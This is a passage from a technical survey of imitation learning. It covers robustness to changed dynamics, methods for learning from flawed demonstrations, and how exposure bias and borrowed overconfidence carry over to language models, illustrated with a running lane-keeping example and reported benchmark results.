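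| Chae and colleagues' method | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |

The Hopper demonstrators scored between about 3,600 and 3,800, each in its own gravity. The new method scored somewhat lower but avoided the worst failures. Taking the lowest reward at each step mattered, since a version that instead picked out the least similar demonstrator by its average over all the practice in an environment reached only 2,020 on Hopper, with a lowest return of 1,354.

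The choice of practice environments also made a large difference. Adding a third environment with normal gravity raised GAIL's average return on Hopper to 2,905 and its lowest to 2,290, close to the new method's 3,164 and 2,316. Behaviour cloning's average and lowest returns fell to 799 and 448, even though it had more data.

The method also worked when gravity and mass varied together. Practice at the four combinations of extreme values gave an average score of 3,043 on Hopper, against 1,636 for GAIL. Chae and colleagues suggest that practising only at the extremes would also work when more quantities vary. But the number of combinations doubles with each added quantity, so ten quantities would need 1,024 environments, each with its own demonstrator. Having less data from each demonstrator was less of a problem. Cutting the data from 50 episodes to 5 barely affected Walker2d, but lowered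 Hopper's average to 2,323.

### An opponent in the simulator

Sometimes the demonstrations come from the deployment environment, but the learner can practise only in an inaccurate simulator. In *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) address this case with an opponent that sometimes takes control and acts against the learner, like the one in their earlier work on the icy road. In this paper, the learner matches the demonstrator's transitions.

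From the learner's point of view, the interruptions change the dynamics. If the opponent has control 5 per cent of the time, an action has its usual result 95 per cent of the time and the result of some other action otherwise. Different opponents produce different dynamics, so a policy that withstands the worst opponent should do reasonably well in every environment that an opponent could produce. This argument for the method holds only if the real environment is one of those.

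If the opponent is in control 5 per cent of the time, this requirement means that the real environment must behave exactly as the simulator does at least 95 per cent of the time. A chance of skidding can meet it, but a heavier car can't, because almost every action has a slightly different result. In the lane example, no opponent that leaves the learner any control could turn $b = 1$ into $b = 1.5$. The argument therefore doesn't strictly cover changes of mass or friction in a deterministic simulator.

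The method nevertheless helped with such changes. Viano and colleagues used ten demonstrations from each of five simulated robots, and let the learner practise for about three million steps in simulations where the mass or joint friction was between half and twice the correct value. Policies trained with a well-chosen opponent transferred better to the correct environment than those trained by ordinary transition matching. They also performed better when the researchers changed the mass or friction again at test time.

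The right strength for the opponent is again hard to choose in advance. The researchers tried giving the opponent between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the control, and chose the best share for each case by running the finished policies in the deployment environment. This requires far less access to that environment than training there, but it still requires some, as well as a way to score the results. They suggest that running a safe policy in both environments and comparing the results could help estimate how wrong the simulator is.

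### Inferring the dynamics

A single robust policy has to compromise between the possible environments, and sometimes no compromise works. For example, a car whose steering may be normal ($b = 1$) or reversed ($b = -1$) needs a positive gain to settle in the first case and a negative gain in the second. A policy that uses only the car's position must therefore fail in at least one case.

One step is enough to tell normal steering from reversed steering. Suppose the car is 1 m from the middle and steers by $-1$. It arrives at 0 m if its steering is normal and at 2 m if its steering is reversed, in which case the policy can switch to the correct gain. In general, dividing the change in position by the steering gives $b$.

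Lu and Tompson designed ADAIL, the method behind the reversed CartPole experiments, to make use of such evidence. The learner practises in many simulated environments but has demonstrations from only one. The method adds two parts to GAIL:

- *An estimator of the dynamics* receives a state, an action and the next state, and predicts quantities such as friction or the strength of a motor. The policy receives the true values during training and the predicted ones in use.
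- *A discriminator that ignores the dynamics.* ADAIL's discriminator also tries to predict the dynamics, and training changes its internal features to make this prediction worse. The aim is to remove information about the environment while keeping information about how well the learner behaves.

On CartPole, the force of each push varied from fully reversed to normal, but all 16 demonstrations used the normal force. GAIL failed when the force was reversed, even though it had practised across the whole range. ADAIL did as well with reversed forces as with normal ones. Its policy depended on the estimates, because it failed throughout the range when given random values instead.

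The benefit of the modified discriminator is less certain. GAIL's average return on Hopper was 2,160 without it and 2,454 with it, but the standard deviations were 612 and 431.

In another test, Lu and Tompson excluded from HalfCheetah's practice a block of gravity and friction values that included those used for the demonstrations. The policy still worked fairly well in most of this block when given the true values, but the estimator made larger errors there, and the policy did worse when it used the estimates. The method therefore does not require a demonstrator in every environment, but it does require a simulator that covers the likely changes. The estimator can also give the policy wrong values when the dynamics are unfamiliar, which is when accurate estimates matter most.

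### Training deviations to shrink

Behaviour cloning can also prepare an agent for some changes. Stable-BC, a method by Mehta and colleagues that penalises growing deviations, has a version for surroundings that designers can't model, such as other drivers.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches an intersection while another car comes from the side. Let $e$ be the distance between the car's current position and the recorded one, and let $d$ be the same distance for the other car. If the policy sets the car's speed directly, then for small deviations

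$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e + m\,d$$

where $k$ is how strongly the policy corrects its own position and $m$ is how strongly it reacts to the other car. If the other car stays within 2 m of a recorded position, with $k = 1$ and $m = 0.5$ per second, the car's own deviation settles at no more than $0.5 \times 2 / 1 = 1$ m. Stable-BC adds a penalty when $k$ is not positive and another that grows with $m$. Setting $m$ to zero would keep the car closest to its recordings, but it would then ignore the other car completely. Training therefore has to balance these penalties against copying the demonstrator's actions.

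One experiment used two simulated drivers at an intersection. In the demonstrations, both tried to cross while keeping away from each other. In one test, the human-driven car stopped taking the self-driving car into account. Over 100 trials, Stable-BC had a lower average cost than ordinary cloning. The cost reflected progress towards the goal and distance from the other car. Stable-BC also beat a method that generates extra training data from a learned model. In one example, the ordinary clone got stuck in the middle of the intersection, while the Stable-BC car let the other car pass and then crossed.

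Changing the other driver did change the dynamics, because the other car responded differently to the learner. But the self-driving car handled exactly as before, so the test doesn't cover changes in handling, such as those caused by ice.

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, tested Stable-BC against a different disturbance, random noise added to the robot's state. They scored a random policy as 0 and an expert policy as 100. Without noise, ordinary cloning and Stable-BC both scored about 95 on Hopper. Cloning fell to 36 and Stable-BC to 61 at a noise level of 0.1, and to 10 and 47 at 0.2. Stable-BC helped less on HalfCheetah, where it scored 19 at the highest noise level and cloning scored 6.

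### Stopping when the recordings run out

More data from the old environment can't always prepare a policy for the new one. In the lane example with $b = 1.5$, a copy of the flawed driver goes beyond the recorded 1 m on its first step. Policies that match every recording can disagree there, and more recordings of the same kind would not settle which is right. Recording the driver's positions in the new car, but not the steering, would show that positions beyond 1 m matter without showing what the driver does there.

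Goel and colleagues therefore give the clone the option to stop. Their method, for a demonstrator who doesn't randomise, works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions from the old environment.
2. Choose any one of these policies to act.
3. Use the state-only recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of the other candidates as *validators*.
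4. In use, compare the validators' actions with the acting policy's at every step, and stop at the first disagreement.

The demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates that remain after step 1, but nobody knows which. Step 3 is to find validators that would rarely stop the learner too late, whichever candidate is the demonstrator's. If they stop it in time, every action it has taken is the one the demonstrator would have chosen.

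Using all the remaining candidates as validators would also be safe, but the car would hardly move, because some candidate is likely to disagree almost anywhere outside the recordings. Goel and colleagues prove that ten randomly drawn validators are enough for the set to be late on at most 10 per cent of the state-only recordings, on average. This number doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of candidates.

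The method has two guarantees. *Completeness* means that the policy rarely stops in the old environment. *Soundness* means that in the new environment, the policy's cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the demonstrator's over the same part of the episode. Both are needed, because a policy that always stops is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be unsafe.

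Neither guarantee limits how often the policy stops in the new environment. If the demonstrator visits similar states in the old and new environments, the policy should rarely stop in either. If the states are completely different, it may stop in every episode.

Soundness also doesn't cover the demonstrator's own flaws. At $b = 1.3$, the flawed driver's copy has a factor of $-0.95$. It never goes more than 1 m from the middle, so the validators may still agree, but after ten steps it is still 60 cm away. The driver would have done the same, so this doesn't count as a loss.

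The guarantees can require a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, and we want 95 per cent confidence that the stopping rate is at most 10 per cent and the extra cost is at most 10 per cent of its maximum. The published bound then requires about a million recorded episodes from each environment, and halving both limits quadruples that number. For ordinary cloning in an unchanged environment, the bound by Foster and colleagues requires about 850 episodes for a similar guarantee. The number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the horizon, under the same conditions as for cloning.

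If the demonstrator randomises, a single disagreement means little, so the method adds up a measure of the difference between policies at each step and stops when the total passes a set budget. If one policy brakes with probability 0.80 and another with probability 0.75 at every step, the method would stop after 56 steps with a budget of 0.1. The guarantee for this version needs even more data. A weaker guarantee covers cases where the candidates don't include the demonstrator's policy. If the best candidate departs from the demonstrator in 1 per cent of episodes, the stopping rate and loss can be on the order of 10 per cent, ignoring constants.

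A practical version worked with far less data than the bounds suggest. Goel and colleagues trained it on 30 demonstrations from the old environment, and had the demonstrator take over whenever the learner stopped. They measured how much of the gap between the ordinary clone's return and the demonstrator's this closed in the new environment:

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Episodes with a handover in the old environment |
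|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only on the pendulum task. When the learner stopped in 5 per cent of old-environment episodes, carefully chosen validators left 0.2 per cent of the gap on that task, compared with 27 per cent for randomly chosen ones. On the other four tasks, random validators and a simple vote among clones did about as well as carefully chosen validators.

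The validators' ability to disagree at all mattered more. Clones trained on the same recordings tend to predict the same actions in unfamiliar states. On BipedalWalker, using such clones as validators closed only 16 per cent of the gap, compared with 51 per cent for validators trained to disagree with the acting policy on the state-only recordings. In one version of Freeway, the demonstrator took the same action in every recorded state, so the clones always agreed and never stopped the learner.

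### When stopping is dangerous

The basic soundness guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops. This is reasonable for a robot arm that can stop safely above a table, but not for a drone in flight or a car in the fast lane. In the blizzard example from Goel and colleagues, the car pulls over safely, but pulling over on ice is itself a manoeuvre that the dry-road recordings don't include.

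Suppose carrying on has a 2 per cent chance of causing a crash and stopping in the lane has a 5 per cent chance. Stopping is then the worse choice, however much the validators disagree. Their disagreement shows that the recordings don't determine the action, but the situation may still be safe, as when they disagree about which of two empty lanes to use. To decide whether to stop, the system would also need to estimate what could go wrong if it stops and if it carries on.

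Handing control to the demonstrator avoids an abrupt stop, and Goel and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee that covers performance over the whole episode. This version assumes the demonstrator can take over at any moment without penalty, but a human passenger may need several seconds to look up and understand the situation. At ten decisions a second, a three-second delay means 30 more steps under a policy that has just run out of guidance.

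A late handover can also do worse than letting the clone continue, as happened in Space Invaders with a demonstrator that always chose its most probable action. On BipedalWalker, stopping didn't help after a single shove at the start of the episode, because the later states looked much like those in the recordings. Milder changes, such as wind or motors at 60 per cent of normal torque, gave less warning than the severe one, and handovers closed only 11 to 14 per cent of the gap. As with DAgger, the demonstrator helps most when a single mistake is easy to correct.

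### Adapting during use

If the policy has to keep acting, it could instead learn from what happens while it is in use. Yoon and Seo begin with a policy trained on expert demonstrations and a much larger collection of recordings of mixed quality. A discriminator estimates how closely each recorded action resembles the expert's, and cloning gives more weight to actions with higher scores. An action that scores 0.8 gets a weight of 4, while one that scores 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

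The mixed recordings made the policy much more robust before it went into use. At the highest noise level, the policy scored 62 on Hopper, compared with 47 for Stable-BC, which didn't have the extra recordings. When the extra recordings came only from fairly skilled policies, the score was 13. Even recordings of random behaviour helped, because they covered states that a competent robot rarely visits. Adding these random recordings raised the score on HalfCheetah from 34 to 50.

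While the robot is operating, the system measures how similar each state is to those in its training data. If the similarity stays below a threshold for more than 20 steps, the system updates the discriminator with the robot's recent experience, treating it as another set of recordings of uncertain quality. It then trains the policy to repeat the robot's recent actions, giving more weight to those that the discriminator scores highly. The robot doesn't need a demonstrator or a reward, and it doesn't try random actions, which could be dangerous.

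This improved performance more than continuing to train with GAIL from the same starting policy and discriminator. Updating only after a detected shift also worked better than updating all the time, and cut training time by about 54 per cent. The return fluctuated less than GAIL's on three of the four robots, but more on Ant.

These experiments added noise to the robot's state but didn't change how the robot responded to actions. The method may be poorly suited to a change in dynamics, because its discriminator scores only a state and an action, not the result. In the lane example with $b = 1.5$, the flawed driver's usual correction would still score highly within 1 m of the middle. The update would then reinforce the steering that sends the car past the middle and further out on the other side.

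## What do flaws in the demonstrations change?

The flawed driver in the lane example oversteers even in the original car. A learner can therefore copy this driver perfectly, in an unchanged environment, and still do the task worse than it could. If $J$ is the total reward and $\pi_{\text{best}}$ the best possible policy, the learner's shortfall has two parts:

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi^*)\right] + \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\right]$$

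The first bracket is the demonstrator's own shortfall, and the second is the loss from imperfect copying. The guarantees for cloning, DAgger and GAIL bound only the second. With $b = 1$, a start 1 m from the middle and the reward $-x^2$, the good driver's total reward is −1 and the flawed driver's is about −1.33. A perfect copy of the flawed driver matches the demonstrator's total but still falls about 0.33 short of the good driver's.

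In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li call these two aims data alignment and task alignment. They define a task by dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. A reward can fit the demonstrations closely without meeting this condition.

### Matching a bad habit

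Adversarial imitation lets the learner find out where its steering leads, but it still rewards the learner for matching the demonstrations. Suppose a GAIL learner in the original car reaches the good driver's gain of 1. From 1 m it steers by −1 and arrives in the middle. In the recordings, the flawed driver steers by −1.5 from the same position and arrives at −0.5 m. An accurate discriminator can tell the two apart, so the better driving gets less reward and training pushes the gain back towards 1.5.

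### Random slips

Averaging actions demonstrated in the same state can remove slips that are equally likely in either direction. If a driver's steering angle is the right one plus an independent slip with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the average of $n$ examples is typically off by about $2/\sqrt{n}$ degrees, which is 1 degree with four examples and 0.2 with a hundred. Adversarial imitation that matched the demonstrator perfectly would reproduce the slips, because it would recover the demonstrator's action probabilities. Using the policy's average action instead of sampling from it would then remove them.

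This only works if the errors centre on the right action. Completely random actions usually centre on zero. If the right action is 0.9 and a third of the examples in that state are random, the average is 0.6, and more data of the same kind won't improve it.

### Averaging two actions or choosing one

Mixtures of demonstrators cause a similar problem. Suppose half the recordings steer by −1 to pass a tree on the left and half steer by +1 to pass it on the right. A cloned policy that models steering with a single bell curve has to give some probability to both. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a curve centred on 0 has an average log-probability of −2, ignoring constants, while one centred on +1 has −4. Cloning maximises log-probability, so it centres the curve on 0, and the policy tends to steer straight at the tree.

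A discriminator scores only the actions the learner takes. Steering by 0 scores badly because no demonstrator did it, and a small move towards either side improves the score, so the learner tends to end up at one of the two peaks in the demonstrated steering.

*ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) tested this without letting the learner practise, which separates the discriminator's effect from that of practice. The discriminator learns to distinguish recorded actions from other actions in the same recorded states, and the policy is trained to choose actions that the discriminator scores higher. In one test, a point had to travel to one of two corners, and the recordings contained 1,000 trips to each. Cloning scored 758 and 779 when trained on each corner's trips separately, but 0.22 when trained on the combined set. The adversarial version scored 758 on the combined set.

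They also mixed 200 episodes from a competent controller for a one-legged robot with 100 episodes of random actions. Cloning's score fell from 631 to 10, and the adversarial version's fell from 622 to 527. The random actions shifted the average but were too spread out to form a separate peak.

The averaging comes from the single bell curve, not from cloning itself. A cloned policy that can represent several peaks doesn't have to average them, but it may still choose a bad one. If a good driver steers by 10 degrees and a poor one by 2, the policy may choose 2, especially if the poor driver supplied most of the data.

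### What a bad habit reveals about the reward

A driver's consistent bad habit produces a single peak in the distribution of demonstrated actions, so neither averaging the actions nor choosing one peak removes it. Inverse reinforcement learning might remove it, if it could infer what the driver was trying to do.

Suppose the learner assumes a reward of the form $-q x^2 - r u^2$, where $q > 0$ penalises distance from the middle and $r \ge 0$ penalises steering. The best total reward from position $x$ onwards is then $-p x^2$ for some $p > 0$. With $b = 1$, the best correction $u$ maximises $-r u^2 - p(x+u)^2$, which gives

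$$u = -\frac{p}{p+r}\,x, \qquad k = \frac{p}{p+r} \le 1$$

Discounting replaces $p$ with $\gamma p$ and leaves the limit at 1. No reward of this form makes the flawed driver's gain of 1.5 optimal. From 1 m, a gain of 1.5 takes the car to half a metre on the far side, while a gain of 0.5 takes it to half a metre on the near side. The two positions are equally good, but reaching the first takes three times as much steering.

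A learner limited to such rewards has to treat some of the flawed driver's steering as a mistake. The closest gain it can explain is 1, with $r = 0$, and a policy trained on that reward would not oversteer. The learner would not correct the cautious driver's gain of 0.5, because the reward $-x^2 - 2u^2$ explains it exactly. If that driver was merely timid, the learner could mistake the timidity for a preference for steering less.

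Allowing more reward functions makes matters worse. If $r$ may be negative, the reward $-x^2 + \tfrac{2}{9}u^2$ fits the flawed driver, because a gain of 1.5 is then the best of all the policies that eventually settle in the middle. But this reward increases with steering, so a learner that doesn't have to settle can get more reward by letting the swings grow. If each swing is 1.2 times the last, the reward is about 0.08 for the first step from 1 m and larger for every later step.

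If a reward can depend on state and action in any way, it can encode the flawed driver's habit, as AIRL's reward does when it fits the demonstrations perfectly. The state-only version of AIRL can't encode the habit this way. It would probably learn a reward from the driver's recordings that is highest near the middle, where the driver ends up. A policy trained on that reward could outperform the driver, and the improvement would come from the assumption that only position matters.

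Zhou and Li also weaken the link to the demonstrator, by considering a set of rewards under which the demonstrator does well, though not necessarily best. They then look for a policy whose largest shortfall under any of these rewards is as small as possible. Their guarantee that this policy is acceptable requires, among other things, that the set contain a reward aligned with the task.

### Extra information

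Methods for imperfect demonstrations all bring in something that the recorded states and actions don't contain:

| Extra information | How a learner can use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Gives more weight to recordings a person considers good | Labelling is slow and subjective |
| Rankings | Infers a reward that puts the recordings in the right order | Several rewards may give the same order |
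| A small set of good demonstrations | Looks for similar behaviour in a larger, mixed set | It may discard good but unfamiliar behaviour |
| Who recorded what | Uses differences in skill to separate good actions from bad | Everyone may share the same flaw |
| An assumption about mistakes | Corrects or ignores actions that look like errors | The assumption may be wrong |

Rankings are unusual because they can show the direction of improvement. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* notes that robots given ranked demonstrations and practice can outperform the best demonstration. Suppose drivers with gains of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 are ranked from worst to best. If each starts 1 m from the middle, their total squared distances from it are 1.33, 1.19 and 1.04. A learner that infers the reward $-x^2$ from this order can reach a gain of 1, which no driver used. However, a reward for steering as little as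 possible could produce the same order, and a learner that inferred it would never return to the middle.

### Weighting recordings with a discriminator

If somebody has picked out a few good episodes, a learner can clone those alone, but it may have too little data. It can instead clone every episode, but *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues) shows that this can leave a shortfall in return that no amount of data removes. If a fraction $\eta$ of the episodes comes from the good demonstrator, the worst-case shortfall stays on the order of $1 - \eta$ times the gap between the good demonstrator's return and the others'. For example, if one episode in five is good and earns 100 while the rest earn 50, the worst-case shortfall is about 40, ignoring constants.

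Discriminator-weighted cloning is meant to use the large set selectively. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, train a discriminator to separate the good set from the mixed one. Some mixed recordings are also good, so labelling them all as bad would make some labels wrong. The training objective corrects for this using $\eta$, an estimate of the share of mixed recordings that are good. The discriminator also receives the probability that the current policy gives to each action, which makes good actions easier to identify once the policy has improved.

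Its output $d$, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, then sets how much each example counts in cloning:

$$\text{good set: } \alpha - \frac{\eta}{d(1-d)}, \qquad \text{mixed set: } \frac{1}{1-d}$$

$\alpha$ controls the overall influence of the good set. In the mixed set, an example with $d = 0.9$ gets a weight of 10 and one with $d = 0.1$ gets about 1.1, so bad examples have much less influence but still have some. If nine tenths of the mixed set is bad and the discriminator is as accurate as these limits allow, the good and bad parts have equal total weight.

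Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In some tests they combined good episodes with 1,000 poor ones, leaving only part of the good data in a separate set. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the good demonstrator:

| Task | Good episodes kept separate | Cloning the good set | Cloning the mixed set | Weighted cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 of 10 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 87.2 |
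| Hopper | 1 of 10 | 24.2 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| Ant | 1 of 10 | 11.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| Robot hand, opening a door | 70 of 100 | 31.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Robot hand, hammering | 10 of 100 | 18.5 | 0.2 | 14.2 |

The method did best on 27 of 36 tests. On Hopper it gained nearly all the benefit of the good episodes hidden in the mixed set, but on the door task ignoring the mixed set would have worked much better.

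Li and colleagues point out that such weights may fail to recover the good demonstrator's policy even with unlimited data. They propose a weight equal to an action's share of the good data divided by its share of all the data. An action that makes up 3 per cent of the good data and 1 per cent of all the data gets a weight of 3, while one the good demonstrator never takes gets 0. In their analysis, this removes the loss that would remain with unlimited data. However, the discriminator that estimates the ratio has to generalise across state-action pairs. If it treats each pair separately, a good action that appears only in the mixed data also gets 0, and the method does no better than cloning the good data.

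Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, object to choosing which actions to imitate by their similarity to a good demonstrator's. Such a method may discard useful recoveries, such as a clumsy driver steering back after straying onto the verge. Their method keeps actions that lead to states the good demonstrator visited, even if the actions look unfamiliar. It outperformed existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks.

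### Correcting actions the teacher may not have meant

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* needs no good set or labels. It assumes that all the teachers are trying to show the same behaviour, and that each recorded action is close to the one the teacher intended. Around every recorded action $a$, the method draws a set $C(s,a)$ of alternatives within a radius $\Delta$. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \bar\pi(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

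where $\bar\pi$ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The loss is small when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action in the set, whichever action that is. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, so the policy drifts towards actions that fit many neighbouring recordings at once.

Suppose three recordings from nearly the same state steer by 8, 11 and 12 degrees. With a radius of 3 degrees, any angle from 9 to 11 is acceptable because it is within 3 degrees of all three. A radius of zero gives ordinary cloning, while a very large radius allows almost any consistent policy, including one that always steers straight ahead. The recommended radius is between 0.2 and 0.5 when the longest possible action has length 1, with larger values for less skilled teachers.

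The method improved on ordinary cloning by 10 per cent at a simulated intersection, 39 per cent at balancing a pole and 21 per cent at moving a can with a simulated robot arm. It improved by 2,370 per cent in a car-racing game, mostly because ordinary cloning did so poorly there. In another test, 20 people each spent two minutes teaching a real robot arm to play air hockey. The robot hit the puck more often with this method than with ordinary cloning or two other variants.

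All the artificial errors in these tests centred on zero. The human errors may not have been centred on zero, so the air hockey result is more informative about real teachers, but it doesn't show that the method removes a consistent habit. In the lane example with a radius of 0.5, the flawed driver's correction of −1.5 at 1 m could become −1, which is right, or −2, which is worse, and nothing in the recordings favours −1. When teachers show several behaviours, the method also tends to settle on one, such as always passing an obstacle on the right. This is fine if either side is acceptable, but not if the teachers had different goals.

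### Demonstrators of unknown skill

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in skill between demonstrators. Its method requires each example to be labelled with who recorded it, but doesn't require anyone's skill level. It assumes that every demonstrator's data mixes examples from the same good policy and the same bad policy, in proportions that differ between demonstrators.

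Suppose Ann's data is 90 per cent good and Ben's is 10 per cent good, and they recorded equal amounts. An action that only the good policy takes comes from Ann nine times out of ten, and one that only the bad policy takes comes from Ben nine times out of ten. Guessing who recorded an action therefore reveals whether it is good. The training has these steps:

1. Start with random guesses about each person's skill, and train a classifier to predict who recorded each example. Its structure turns this prediction into an estimate of whether the example is good.
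2. Recalculate each person's skill as the share of their examples that the classifier considers good, and repeat. If everyone's estimated skill comes out nearly the same, start again.
3. Ask an expert about a few examples. The data alone can't show which of the two groups is the good one, so the labels may need swapping. The main experiments used five questions, but one worked about as well.
4. Let the learner practise, with the estimate as its reward. The estimate keeps improving as training compares the learner's behaviour with the most promising recordings.

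The experiments combined examples from a fully trained controller and a partly trained one to imitate six demonstrators. In one test the good share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and in the other from 5 to 15 per cent:

| Task and average good share | Average of the data | GAIL on all data | New method | GAIL on good data only | Good controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 50% | 4,016 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 | 6,766 |
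| HalfCheetah, 50% | 9,989 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, 50% | 191 | 77 | 305 | 294 | 340 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 3,097 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 | 5,639 |
| Ant, 10% | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 5,222 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, 10% | 71 | 37 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker2d, 10% | 1,063 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

Ordinary GAIL and cloning both scored below the average of their demonstrations in all eight cases. The new method beat that average in seven of them, but never scored as high as the good controller.

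Good demonstrations were harder to identify when most of the demonstrations were poor. On the Ant task with 10 per cent good data, only about half the examples that the classifier first labelled good were actually good. Practice and relabelling raised this share to 98 per cent.

The method also requires choosing what share of the data to treat as good, and Pan and colleagues used the true share. On Ant with 10 per cent good data, a setting of 5 per cent worked just as well, but 15 per cent cut the score from 5,932 to 3,663 and 20 per cent cut it to 1,757. A low guess is therefore safer when the true share is unknown.

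If all six demonstrators oversteered in the same way, their data would not differ in this respect, so the method would have no basis for treating the oversteering as a flaw.

### Learners that beat their demonstrator

Whether a learner has "beaten" its demonstrator depends on what it is compared with. A learner that exceeds the average of a mixed set may only have found the better parts of that set. Even plain cloning exceeded the average of its data in the test by Hudson and colleagues, scoring 758 and 779 from one-corner recordings that averaged 717 and 708.

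In *ARM-IRL*, Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan (2025) trained several imitation methods to restore electricity to important customers in a simulated power network while rerouting its communications around routers under attack. They report that AIRL did "better than the expert" on this combined task, but this means only that it reached the goal in fewer steps on average.

The expert was a set of hand-written rules. One part chose which switches to open and close, and another redirected data to the neighbouring router that lost the fewest packets. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might not be optimal for the combined problem. DAgger also beat the expert when the task was only to switch power lines, so beating the expert isn't unique to adversarial methods.

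It is not clear why AIRL did better. A perfect fit would have reproduced the rules' behaviour, including its delays. The learned reward may have been negative at most steps, which would have encouraged the learner to finish early, but the experiments don't test this. They are fair evidence that an imitation learner can outperform a mediocre set of rules, but not that AIRL can identify its demonstrator's mistakes.

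### Flawed demonstrations in a changed environment

The experiments on weighted cloning, counterfactual cloning and demonstrators of unknown skill tested each learner in the environment its recordings came from. Yoon and Seo trained on recordings of mixed quality and added noise during use, but did not change the dynamics. None of these results shows whether a method that removes flaws still helps once the dynamics change.

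The lane example suggests that it may not, because the flawed driver's copy does worse than the good driver's in a more responsive car but better in a sluggish one. A method that ranks the drivers by their results in the original car would discard the flawed driver's recordings, which are the better ones if the steering then becomes sluggish. Choosing actions by where they lead has a similar weakness, because the recordings show where they led under the old dynamics. A correction of −1 from 1 m looks ideal at $b = 1$ because it reaches the middle, but it gets only halfway at $b = 0.5$.

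## Does the same contrast hold for language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training it on a huge body of text, developers usually train it further on prompts paired with good answers. This *supervised fine-tuning* is behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and training maximises the log-probability of the tokens the demonstrator wrote. The demonstrator may be a person or another model.

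Text has much simpler dynamics than a car. Each new token is added to the end of the text, so the current text and the new token fully determine the next state, and practising writing requires only computation. Only the things that respond to the text can change, such as the user, the tools the model operates, or the rules for marking its answers.

A language model's prompt often describes the rules of its environment, so the model may be able to read about a change that a car would have to discover, such as more responsive steering. A demonstrator who follows written instructions would follow new ones too, and so would a perfect copy. When a cloned model fails after such a change, it has usually failed to copy what the demonstrator would do in situations outside the recordings. This differs from the lane example, where even an exact copy of the flawed driver left the road.

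### Exposure bias

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from text the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and it is a form of policy-induced shift.

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that answers a question by finding several passages in turn and adding each one to its search query. A wrong passage stays in the query and affects every later search. The paper addresses this with a version of DAgger that trains the system on queries containing its own wrong passages. No human has to supply the right next step, because the list of correct passages determines what to look for next in every state.

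When a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model whose token probabilities are available, researchers can measure exposure bias directly. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure called excess accumulated error:

$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

Here $R(l)$ is the student's total divergence from the teacher over $l$ tokens when the student continues its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ is its average divergence per token when it continues the teacher's text. If $\epsilon(l)$ is 0.02 over 100 tokens and $R(l)$ is 2.6, the excess over $l\,\epsilon(l) = 2$ is 30 per cent. The excess would be zero if the student's earlier mistakes did not increase its later divergence.

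How much accumulated errors matter seems to depend on what the model generates. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that they may matter little in text, but found a considerable drop in quality when a model generated audio. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that exposure bias persisted in student models that handle both images and text.

A language model can often recover easily from mistakes in text. After a wrong step in a calculation, it can write "that is too high" and try again, if it has learned to do so. But an agent that has deleted the wrong file may be unable to restore it.

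### Borrowed confidence

In text, the equivalent of a too forceful action is a statement more confident than the model's information justifies. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that cloning causes this overconfidence whenever the demonstrator knew something the model doesn't. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time when it expresses 80 per cent confidence.

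Let $z$ be the missing information. The best available copy of the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s, z)$$

Sampling from this policy is equivalent to guessing a value for $z$ and then acting as the demonstrator would have acted after observing it.

Suppose the writers of the demonstrations looked up the year each bridge opened and stated it without hedging. For a bridge that isn't in the demonstrations, the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.4, and 1932 and 1933 a probability of 0.3 each. It will also state one of these years without hedging, and even its best guess, 1931, has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. If the writers had expressed uncertainty in 2 per cent of their answers, the model would learn to do so about as often, even if its answers were much less reliable than theirs.

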